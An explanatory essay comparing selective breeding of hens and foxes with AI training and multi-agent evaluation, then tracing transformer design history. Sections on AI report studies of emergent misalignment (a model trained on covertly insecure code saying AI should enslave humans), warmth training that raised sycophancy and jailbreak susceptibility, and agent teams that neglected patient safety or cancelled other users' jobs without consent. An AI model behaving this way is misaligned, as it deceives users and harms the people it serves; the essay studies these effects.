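After seven generations, Craig and Muir (1996) ran a fairer test, described in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, a companion paper with the same title. They put three stocks into both single cages and 12-hen cages: the selected line, the control line, and a commercial strain from the same origin that its breeders had kept selecting by egg records from single cages. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014) report the results in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*.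 In single cages, the commercial hens laid the most eggs and the control hens the fewest. In 12-hen cages, the selected hens laid the most, and mortality by 58 weeks of age was 20% in the selected line, 54% in the control and 89% in the commercial strain.

The comparison with the control is the stronger evidence for Muir's method, because the two lines came from the same stock and were now kept in the same housing. The 89% figure is harder to interpret because a company bred that strain outside the experiment, so other differences in breeding may have contributed. Muir and colleagues also date the strain's sample to 20 years after the first, which is hard to reconcile with an experiment that began in 1982 and a comparison published in 1996. Few farms would have seen such losses, because farmers trim beaks and dim the lights.

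Craig and Muir also found that in the 12-hen cages, the selected hens attacked and threatened one another less than the control hens did, and the commercial hens were the most aggressive. But when they staged contests between pairs of birds, the selected and control hens did not differ, and the selected males were more aggressive than the control males. Muir's nickname for the line, the Kinder Gentler Bird, was therefore only partly accurate. One possible reason is that he chose families by how the daughters got on in a cage, which is a poor guide to how their brothers fight.

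In the comparison that Craig and Muir published, the most aggressive stock descended from hens tested alone. A hen in a single cage cannot improve her record by attacking others, so the stock's aggression must have come along with something else the breeders wanted, or by chance. ProSocial World (2016) gives a popular version of the story with a different design, in which the breeders chose the most productive hen in each cage, who was the biggest bully and had suppressed the laying of the others. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, which uses the hens as a lesson in how to evaluate scientists, likewise describes the most productive hens as the nastiest.

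### Why choosing the best hen can fail

Ellen and colleagues explain the problem by splitting a hen's genetic influence in two. Her direct genetic effect, A_D, is the effect of her genes on her own record. Her social genetic effect, A_S, is the effect of her genes on the record of each cage mate. In a cage of n hens, one hen's record is

P = her own A_D + the A_S of each of her n − 1 cage mates + non-genetic effects

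Her own A_S does not appear in her record at all. It appears in the records of the other birds. Her total breeding value, which measures what her genes do to the average of the population, therefore has to count it once for every cage mate:

Total breeding value = A_D + (n − 1)A_S

Suppose hens in cages of nine lay 250 eggs each, and one hen has genes that add 10 eggs to her own record and take 2 from each of her eight cage mates. She lays 260 and the others 248, so a breeder looking for the best hen will choose her. Her total breeding value is 10 + 8 × (−2) = −6. Once every hen in the flock has these genes, each gains 10 eggs from her own genes and loses 16 because of her cage mates' genes, so the average falls to 244. A breeder who compares whole cages would reject a cage of such hens, because it would lay 54 fewer eggs than an ordinary one.

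One hen like this does not ruin a flock. What matters is whether good layers tend to be bad company. Write σ²_D for the variance of the direct effects, σ_DS for the covariance between direct and social effects, and σ²_P for the total variance in the hens' records. If cage mates are unrelated, the breeder's equation becomes

R = S × [σ²_D + (n − 1)σ_DS] / σ²_P

Without social effects, the fraction is ordinary heritability. With them, selecting the best individuals lowers the average whenever

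σ²_D + (n − 1)σ_DS < 0

In a cage of nine, this happens if the genes that make a hen lay one extra egg also reduce each cage mate's laying by more than an eighth of an egg on average. In the example above, the reduction is a fifth of an egg.

The same problem arises when hens are tested alone. Their records contain no social effects, but selection still raises A_D, and A_S changes with it through the same covariance. The condition for a fall in the average is therefore the same, provided that the genes affect a hen's own laying equally in both kinds of cage. This is why the commercial strain could do best in single cages and worst when housed with others, even if no hen had ever gained from bullying.

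The covariance differs between populations. Ellen and colleagues used measured genetic values to predict how one generation of selection would change the survival of hens with untrimmed beaks, assuming a selection strength of one standard deviation throughout.

| Who is chosen, and who shared the cage | Purebred hens | Crossbred hens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best individuals, unrelated cage mates | +9.7 days | −8.1 days |
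| Best individuals, full sisters | +15.5 days | +8.1 days |
| Best groups, unrelated cage mates | +9.6 days | +10.5 days |
| Best groups, full sisters | +22.1 days | +24.1 days |

Among the crossbred hens, birds with genes for a long life tended to shorten the lives of their cage mates, so choosing the longest-lived individuals would make later generations die sooner. Among the purebreds, choosing individuals would work as well as choosing groups, as long as the cage mates were unrelated. Choosing individuals is therefore risky when nobody has measured how the birds affect each other's survival.

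Selecting individuals did fail in an earlier experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, which Ellen and colleagues summarise. When Wade selected individual flour beetles for larger populations, the next generation's populations were smaller. Selecting whole groups worked both to increase and to decrease population size.

Social effects also help to explain why Muir's line changed so fast. *The genetic architecture of socially-affected traits* (Brinker, Bijma and colleagues, 2018) cites estimates that social effects make up 33 to 76% of the heritable variation in hens' survival. A breeder who looks only at direct effects cannot use that part. In Muir's first generations, the response exceeded the selection differential, which would mean a heritability above 1. That is impossible for an ordinary trait, but it was possible here because a daughter of a good family gets better cage mates as well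 as better genes of her own.

### Groups or families

Muir's cages held families, which makes it hard to say what he selected. The blog post *Productive chickens* (2013) criticises advocates of group selection for citing the hens without mentioning that the birds were close relatives and that the researchers conceived the method as kin selection. Kin selection favours a gene because the gene helps relatives who are likely to carry it too. According to Hamilton's rule, a helpful act can evolve if rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the recipient and r their relatedness.

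The post is right about the history, since Craig and Muir themselves wrote that they had selected on the group performance of kin. Muir's procedure still counts as group selection in the breeder's sense, because he kept or discarded whole groups by their joint performance. The remaining dispute is theoretical. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* treats the kin and group accounts as equivalent descriptions of the same process, while van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, argues that some group selection is not kin selection and that Hamilton's rule sometimes predicts the wrong direction of selection. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* questions whether evidence alone can settle the dispute, since part of it is philosophical.

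Group selection can work without families, as it did when Wade put his beetles into groups at random. Families can also help when nobody selects groups. In *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) kept quail in cages of 16 and selected them for weight at 43 days. They ranked individual birds by the same statistical method in two lines, but housed one line with half-siblings and the other with unrelated birds. Weight rose by 1.30 g from one three-weekly hatch to the next in the line housed with relatives, and by 0.13 g in the other. Mortality was also lower among relatives, at 6.6% compared with 8.5%.

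A quail caged with its siblings shares many of their genes. If the family is aggressive, its siblings probably attack it, and its low weight counts against the whole family. Housing relatives together therefore makes a bird's own record partly reflect how its genes affect its cagemates.

### Why the method did not take over the industry

Rejecting whole families leaves fewer families to breed from, so inbreeding rises and useful genes disappear by chance. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel consider pure group selection unsustainable for this reason. They prefer to rank individuals from many families and give some weight to the group's result. In their quail, giving the group a weight of about 20% would have come close to the best possible response to selection.

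Ellen and colleagues also tried to reduce cannibalism within the normal operations of a breeding company. They kept the candidates in single cages and chose among them by the survival of relatives in family cages. In the three generations with a full comparison, hens from the high-survival line lived 26 to 29 days longer than hens from a line selected for low survival. Compared with an unselected line, they lived 13 days longer in the first generation, 12 days less in the fifth and 19 days longer in the sixth. The main difficulty was that the company had to mate the candidates before most of the survival data came in.

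Crossing caused another problem, since commercial laying hens are usually crosses between lines. Muir, Cheng and Croney cite a personal communication that when Muir's line was crossed with a commercial one, the offspring's rates of death and fighting were closer to the commercial line's than to Muir's. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that a company might have to use group selection on both parent lines, or select based on how the crosses perform.

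Farmers also had the alternative of trimming beaks, which works at once but hurts the bird and has to be repeated in every generation. Brinker and colleagues report mortality of 22 to 37% in crossbred hens with whole beaks, against 2 to 3% in the same crosses with trimmed beaks. Many breeding companies already take some account of social effects without measuring them, because they test cockerels by the results of small groups of their daughters.

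Breeding calmer hens also raises an ethical objection. Muir, Cheng and Croney warn that a hen's ability to cope with crowding does not justify crowding her. They give the example of breeding hens that no longer dust-bathe, which would save the cost of providing dust but leave the birds with fewer ways to get rid of parasites.

### Agents tested alone and in teams

Developers have mostly tested AI models individually, as breeders tested the commercial hens. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning AI Teams* that companies train and evaluate good behaviour in a single agent dealing with a single user. An agent is an instance of a model that uses tools to work through a task, for example by writing files and running programs. People increasingly use agents in teams.

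The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers), all running on the same Claude version. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

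Teams caught fewer cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four versions had gaps of 12 to 17 points. How a version behaved on its own, or in one kind of team, was therefore a poor guide to how it behaved in another kind of team.

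These agents did not fight, but each programmer tended to finish its own module and leave the safety of the whole program to somebody else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Across all five versions, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. The link was much weaker on the news task.

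The most reliable remedy was to appoint one programmer as safety lead and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. This raised the sepsis score to 32 points above an ordinary team's. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that were more like hens at a shared feeder, because each worked for a different user and they all needed the same limited resource. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models. In each scenario, it compared a team of these agents to a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users.

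In one setting, agents acting for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In another setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. Often an agent had placed the order before reading the message about the request.

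With the shared budget, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. (A Claude model judged consent, and the researchers did not check its verdicts against human ones.) Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Muir's method removed bullies because they lowered the cage's total, but a developer who kept the teams with the highest total might favour agents that cancel other people's work.

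In both studies, the researchers changed the teams' instructions, roles and software but not the models' weights, so neither study bred models by group. Such changes are closer to trimming hens' beaks than to breeding calmer hens, but they can be very effective. In a simulated clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

The studies also do not show that selecting models by their solo results makes teams worse. That would require versions that do better alone to do worse together, as with the crossbred hens. The clinic offers a rough check because the researchers ran all five models there. In the harder half of its scenarios, information about each urgent patient arrived in pieces over several calls. The table gives the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the patient who had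 to move.

| Model | One agent for all patients | One agent per patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% |

A developer who chose by the first column would take GPT-5.6-sol, which came only third in teams. But the two models that did worst alone also did worst in teams, so choosing by solo results would mostly have favoured better team members. Five models are far too few to estimate a covariance, but these results look more like those of the purebred hens than the crossbred ones.

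### Teams of copies and mixed teams

Researchers have selected teams of neural networks for breeding, on a much smaller scale. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes a group of ten wheeled robots, each the size of a sugar cube, that pushed tokens to a wall. One robot could push a small token and earned one point for itself. A large token needed at least two robots and earned one point for every robot in the group. Two robots that pushed a large token together therefore earned the group ten points, compared with two points if each had pushed a small token. Each still earned only one point for itself, and one might have to wait for the other.

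Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated such groups and found that the robots' altruism depended on their relatedness and on the costs and benefits of helping. According to the summary in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots evolved to push small tokens, while related robots cooperated to push large ones at their own expense. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports that, over 500 generations, robots always paired with a clone of themselves came to help each other often, while robots with unrelated partners actively avoided helping.

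Copies of a model version are clones too, with a relatedness of 1. If all nine agents in a team run on the same version, each has the same A_D and receives the same A_S from each of its eight teammates. The team's average then directly measures the version's total breeding value, apart from luck and differences in role. If a version scores 10 points above a reference when it works alone and 6 points below it in a team of nine copies, the eight teammates lower each copy's score by 16 points, or 2 points per teammate. Srinivasan and colleagues' comparison of one agent with nine has roughly this form.

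A developer could therefore test each candidate version as a team of copies and build on the version whose team does best. This would apply Muir's method without its inbreeding problem, as long as the developer keeps the files of the rejected versions.

A single result from a mixed team cannot show which members helped and which did harm. A careless version may look fine because eight careful teammates catch its mistakes, but a team of nine copies would expose the fault. The highest scorer in a mixed team may also have done well at its teammates' expense. To separate these effects, a developer would have to swap versions in and out and repeat the test many times. Ellen and colleagues say that breeders need about 250 to 500 groups to estimate direct and social effects accurately. Copies of a model are exact, which should reduce that number, but team tests take a lot of compute. Paliskara and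 colleagues needed about 3.4 billion tokens to run a team of Opus 5 agents once through 74 scenarios.

Mixed teams are nevertheless the only way to find out how a version behaves towards agents that aren't its copies. Pigs and fish behave differently towards relatives, and a model might likewise cooperate well with its own copies, which share its habits, but badly with another company's agents. A version that will work only with its copies therefore needs a different test from one that will negotiate with other companies' agents.

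The best way to select also depends on the task. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, bred simulated robots in teams whose members were either genetically identical or mixed, and selected them either individually or by team. The best combination depended on how much cooperation the task required.

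## Tame foxes: what else changes when one trait is selected

The aggression of the hens bred from single-cage egg records may have been a correlated response, a change in one trait caused by selection on another. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment on such responses in Siberia, breeding foxes only for tameness. He wanted to know why dogs, pigs, cattle and other domestic animals so often have white patches, floppy ears, curly tails and long breeding seasons, a set of traits that biologists now call the domestication syndrome. He suspected that people had bred all these animals for tameness and that the other traits were side effects.

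### Breeding only from the tamest

Belyaev began with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, describes how the team scored them. Every month, from the age of one month to six or seven, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. When the foxes reached sexual maturity, the team sorted them into classes:

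- Class III foxes fled or bit.
- Class II foxes let people handle them but showed no friendliness.
- Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined at people.
- Class IE, the "domesticated elite", sought people out, whimpered for attention and licked them. The team had to add this class in the sixth generation.

Elite foxes made up 2% of the selected foxes in the sixth generation, 18% of pups by the tenth, 35% by the twentieth and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations. According to Trut in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, the figure was still about 70% after 58 generations, although she thought the foxes had become even more affectionate.

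The team did not train the foxes, and it limited their contact with people. It also moved embryos between tame mothers and mothers from a line bred for aggression. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers, so neither the womb nor the upbringing caused the difference in behavior.

In later years, the team bred from 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. If tameness scores follow a bell curve, that gives a selection differential of about 1.75 standard deviations. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) instead reports that the team bred from the tamest 10%, which gives the same differential. Trut's group estimated that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how foxes defend themselves against people. The breeder's equation then predicts a response of 0.35 × 1.75, or about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. By this rough estimate, the average fox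 after six generations would be as tame as the tamest one in 8,000 of the founders' population. A fox that tame was unlikely to be among the 130 founders, so licking and whimpering could seem to come from nowhere when they appeared.

### The traits that came along

White patches appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and rolled tails. Shorter legs and tails, underbites and overbites appeared after 15 to 20 generations. Most of these traits were rare, found in anywhere from a few foxes per 10,000 to a few per hundred.

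Changes in the foxes' physiology were more widespread. After 12 generations, their blood levels of stress hormones were slightly more than half those of a control group, and by generations 28 to 30 they had halved again. Pups first showed fear at nine weeks or later, instead of six, which gave them longer to get used to people. The foxes also matured about a month earlier.

The breeder's equation can be extended to a trait that nobody selects. If breeders select on trait X, the response in trait Y is

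R_Y = S_X × cov_A(X, Y) / V_X

where V_X is the total variance of X and cov_A(X, Y) is the genetic covariance, which measures how far the genes that raise X also tend to raise Y. Suppose Y is as heritable as tameness and has a genetic correlation of 0.3 with it. Y would then shift by 1.75 × 0.35 × 0.3, or 0.18 of its own standard deviations per generation. In ten generations, that is a large change in a trait that nobody was choosing.

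The two main causes of genetic covariance are pleiotropy, in which one gene affects both traits, and linkage, in which separate genes lie so close together on a chromosome that offspring usually inherit both. Belyaev explained the changes in the foxes by pleiotropy, proposing that genes that regulate hormones and the nervous system affect both temperament and the development of the body. A more recent version of this explanation concerns the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that migrate through the body and help to form pigment cells, cartilage, hormone glands and parts of the skull. Selection for tameness might reduce the number of these cells and so alter all of these parts at once.

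### Foxes from Prince Edward Island

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada. Farmers there had bred foxes since the 1880s and had deliberately selected unusual coats, including white spotting. A 1922 photograph shows the fur promoter Leo Frank holding a fox. Frank supplied 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. Trut had written in 1999 that the founders were farm foxes and already tamer than wild ones, but Dugatkin still described them as effectively wild.

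The critics also collected figures on how common the traits were in Belyaev's selected line and in unselected farm foxes.

| Trait | Selected | Unselected | Seen earlier on Canadian farms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Not known |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

The Canadian history disproves the popular story that selection for tameness created these traits from nothing. Selection for tameness could still have made them more common, as a correlated response. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (Gleeson and Wilson, 2023) summarises a similar reply by the archaeologist Melinda Zeder, who argued that signs of the syndrome in the founders cannot be evidence against it.

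Chance is a more serious problem. Both fox populations descend from few animals, so a gene for white patches could have become common in one of them by luck. Lord and colleagues also found no data on whether the tamer foxes within the selected line were more likely to have white patches, as they should be if the same genes cause both. In rats bred for tameness, white spotting and reduced fear were not inherited together. A curled tail may not be a separate trait, since foxes raise their tails when they are excited.

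Trut had reported that the tame foxes had shorter, wider snouts. But when Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021) measured 73 skulls for *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, they found very little difference between the selected and unselected farm foxes. Wild foxes differed from both groups about three times as much as the groups differed from each other, and had braincases about 7% larger for their size. Fur farming seems to have changed the skulls more than selection for tameness did. The change may not have been genetic, since the wild foxes also ate a different diet and mostly lived several decades earlier.

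In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Wright and colleagues (2020) replied that the critics' criteria were too strict and excluded changes that nearly all domestic animals share, such as smaller brains. But they too doubted that pleiotropy was the cause. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson objected that many of the brain-size comparisons used the wrong wild animal. One study had compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which are probably feral descendants of early domestic ones.

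Gleeson and Wilson accept that domestication syndrome exists but attribute it to changes that captivity brings to many species, such as less competition between males for mates and more stress on mothers. If they are right, similar animals kept in similar conditions would change in the same ways even if those changes had no special link to tameness.

The fox experiment is strong evidence that selection can quickly change temperament, along with the stress hormones and early development that temperament depends on. The evidence that a package of unrelated physical traits changes with it is much weaker. White patches are the best candidate for such a trait. Breeding several lines selected for tameness alongside several unselected ones would show whether the patches keep appearing with tameness.

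### Warmer models that make more mistakes

Training an AI model for one trait can also change others. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five language models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer, using answers that another model had rewritten in a friendlier style. They then compared each model with its original. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which were to use empathy, reassurance and an informal tone but preserve every fact.

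The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks where mistakes matter, such as medical questions and conspiracy theories. The models did worst when users said they were upset or vulnerable. According to a summary by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), they were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Most models deny that coughing can prevent a heart attack, but one warm model called coughing an interesting response and speculated about how it might help.

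The researchers also retrained some of the models to sound colder. These made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the extra errors. Unlike with GPT-4o's flattery, nobody had rewarded the warm models for pleasing users. But the instructions did ask for answers that validated people's feelings, which is close to validating their beliefs. Some of the agreement may therefore have been closer to the trained trait than the word "warmth" suggests.

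Better training data may prevent some of the damage. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to jailbreak (talk into breaking their safety rules). Rewriting the users' side of the training conversations to be disagreeable, and pairing it with warm, calming answers, reduced the problem in tests on four models. A model that sees warmth only in friendly conversations may learn compliance along with it. That resembles linkage, which breeders can break by further crossing, more than pleiotropy, where one gene affects both traits and crossing can't separate them.

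### Narrow training with broad effects

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more dramatic side effect. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a small set of chosen questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

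In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and training on the same kind of code did not make the model hostile. The hostile model had apparently learned from the deceit in its examples as well as from the code.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got similar results by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights.

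Training one good behaviour can also improve others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero, although they had only given advice in training. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

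Training often has narrower effects than these. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Published experiments probably make broad effects seem more common than they are, because a model that learns exactly what its developers taught it is less interesting to write about. Developers who try to breed docility into AI may therefore change more than they intended, or produce docility that doesn't extend beyond the situations in training.

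### What takes the place of shared genes

Trut selected from foxes that already differed, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues changed each model directly. Genetic covariance describes differences among individuals, so it cannot explain the changes in the models.

But all of a model's behaviours depend on the same weights. Suppose a training step reduces the error on task A. It changes the weights by −η × g_A, where η is the step size and g_A is the list of slopes of A's error, one for each weight. For a small step, the error on another task, B, changes by approximately

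−η × (g_A · g_B)

The dot means multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, training on A also improves B. If it is negative, B gets worse, and if it is zero, B stays about the same. This sum has the same role as genetic covariance in the foxes, but it can change after every step because the slopes change with the weights.

The formula does not explain why two behaviours are connected. One likely reason is that a language model learns from text by many kinds of writers, and represents the kind of writer as well as the subject. Training on examples of secretly insecure code can strengthen a general tendency to write like someone malicious. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They compared a model's internal activity before and after such training and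 identified a pattern that they associated with a "toxic persona". Artificially strengthening the pattern made the model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model.

This could also explain why training on Kutasov's ethical advice carried over while practice on the test did not. A model can most easily give good advice on many different dilemmas by representing a person with good judgement, but it can pass a narrow test by learning which answers that test rewards. Nobody has shown that this happened in Claude.

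### Measuring traits that nobody selected

A developer can measure side effects much better than Belyaev could, because the developer can still ask the unchanged original model the same questions as the new one. This requires more than the standard tests of general ability, on which the warm models did about as well as the originals. The warm models made more errors on the researchers' factual and medical questions, even with nothing added to them, and the gap grew when the researchers added false beliefs or emotional remarks.

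Lord and colleagues set three requirements for a trait of the domestication syndrome, and all of them can be adapted to models:

- **Onset.** The trait should appear, or quickly become more common, when selection begins. A developer can test saved checkpoints to see whether errors increase as warmth does.
- **Frequency.** The trait should be more common in the selected population. A developer can compare the new model with the original and with a control, such as the cold models, that had the same amount of training.
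- **Association.** Within the selected population, tamer animals should be more likely to have the trait. A developer can repeat the training with different random starts and different data, and check whether the warmest versions make the most errors.

The last comparison also matters when a company chooses which version of a model to release. If it trains twenty versions and releases the warmest, it is selecting among variants as Trut did, and any errors that go with warmth across the twenty will be what breeders call a correlated response. Those errors would add to the ones that training had already caused in all twenty.

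Rare side effects are also easier to count in models than in foxes. To reliably distinguish a 0.23% rate of floppy ears from a 0.17% rate, Trut's team would have needed roughly 87,000 foxes in each group. It raised about 45,000 in the first forty years. A developer can collect 87,000 answers from each of two models in a day, but still has to think of questions that would reveal the side effects.

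## Transformer language models and theories of technological evolution

Engineers who build a language model can take parts from any published design, including a competitor's, whereas Belyaev's foxes could inherit only from the parents he chose for them. Historians, economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether technology that develops this way evolves. Language models are a good test case because researchers have dated and described so many of the changes in their design.

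In 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, a neural network for translating text. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more of the second token's value the network mixes into the first. This step, called attention, lets any word in a text draw directly on any other. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) says the transformer is still the dominant design for language models. The 2017 version had an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation, but most language models today keep only the decoder, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

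### How the design changed

Attention alone ignores word order, so a transformer needs to mark each token's position. The 2017 version used a fixed pattern of sine and cosine waves. BERT and GPT, early models from Google and OpenAI, instead learned their position markers in training. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) traces that method to a rival family of translation models, so the method was borrowed.

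In 2021 Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi, a Chinese company, redesigned this component to meet a requirement. They wanted the match between two tokens to reflect how far apart they are, wherever they stand in the text. Their method, RoPE, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. For a pair of numbers from a query q at position m and a key k at position n,

(R(mθ)q) · (R(nθ)k) = q · R((n − m)θ)k

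where R(a) means rotation by the angle a. If θ is 10°, tokens at positions 3 and 5 turn by 30° and 50°, and tokens at positions 103 and 105 turn by 1,030° and 1,050°. The difference is 20° in both cases.

RoPE spread through its published paper. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Numeric Anomaly Detection in Power Systems* (2025) notes that Meta's LLaMA and the Chinese model ChatGLM adopted it, and *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) calls it standard in many language models. Later changes were small. YaRN, for example, rescales the angles so that an existing model can handle longer texts after limited retraining. Other methods are still used, which *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) attributes to the different needs of different kinds of model.

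Mixture of experts was a recombination. A layer of this kind contains many small networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where the sum covers only the chosen experts, Eᵢ is what expert i computes from the input x, and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it. The idea dates from 1991. Early in 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google built such layers into an older type of network, months before Shazeer co-authored the transformer paper. Google researchers later moved them into transformers, and in 2023 the French company Mistral published the weights of a model that used them. By September 2026, ten of eleven leading open-weight models used only a fraction of their weights on each token. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, or about 4%.

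Reinforcement learning for reasoning spread differently. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, but it kept the method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a similar model, R1, and described how it had trained it. For each maths problem, the model writes a group of answers and a program checks them. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to

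Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

where rᵢ is the score of answer i. If 4 answers out of 16 are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. One version that DeepSeek trained this way, with no worked examples, rose from 15.6% to 71% on a set of competition problems. Reinforcement learning was decades old, so this was a planned recombination too. OpenAI's rivals learned first that it could work, and only later how to do it.

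Attention has changed in several directions at once. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, classified 58 releases from 14 lines of models. Hybrids, which mix different ways of using earlier text, such as full attention in some layers and a substitute that needs less computation in the rest, made up none of the 6 releases from 2022–2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024–2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026. The rise from 36% to 63% would be borderline statistically significant in random samples, but the researchers, who work for the model developer Alibaba, chose well-documented releases, and several leading companies keep their designs secret.

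One of the substitutes revives an older design. Before 2017, recurrent networks read text word by word and kept a running summary of fixed size. The transformer dropped this summary, but five of the eleven leading open-weight models now use a modern form of it in about three-quarters of their layers.

### What the theories predict

Theorists of technology disagree about what evolves. Thomas Misa reviewed a collection of essays on the subject for *American Scientist* (2001) and found answers ranging from nation-states to gene-like "techno-memes". The collection's editor, the physicist John Ziman, had set out his own view in *The industrial evolution* (1996). He drew on a tradition that includes the psychologist Donald Campbell, who in 1960 described creative thought as blind variation and selective retention.

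The historian George Basalla (1988) wrote about artefacts, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter (1982) about firms, and the economist and engineer W. Brian Arthur (2009) about components. The economist Giovanni Dosi (1982) wrote about paradigms, which are engineers' shared ideas of which problems matter and what a solution looks like. In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990), Anderson and Tushman studied how industries settle on a standard.

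| Theory | What varies | What is inherited | What selects | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campbell | Ideas | Ideas that passed earlier tests | The thinker's judgement, then other people's | Usefulness does not guide which ideas appear |
| Ziman | Designs and the concepts behind them | Concepts, often from several fields | Science, company research and the market | Mixed ancestry, with both design and selection |
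| Basalla | Artefacts of one type | The form of earlier artefacts | People under economic, military, social and cultural pressure | Every new design has an ancestor |
| Nelson and Winter | Firms' routines | Routines that a firm keeps using | Profit, which lets some firms grow | Firms keep their own ways of working |
| Dosi | Solutions within a paradigm | Engineers' shared assumptions | Research institutions, then markets | Long progress in one direction, with rare breaks |
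| Anderson and Tushman | Designs that compete after a breakthrough | The dominant design | Competition in the industry | One standard, then small improvements |
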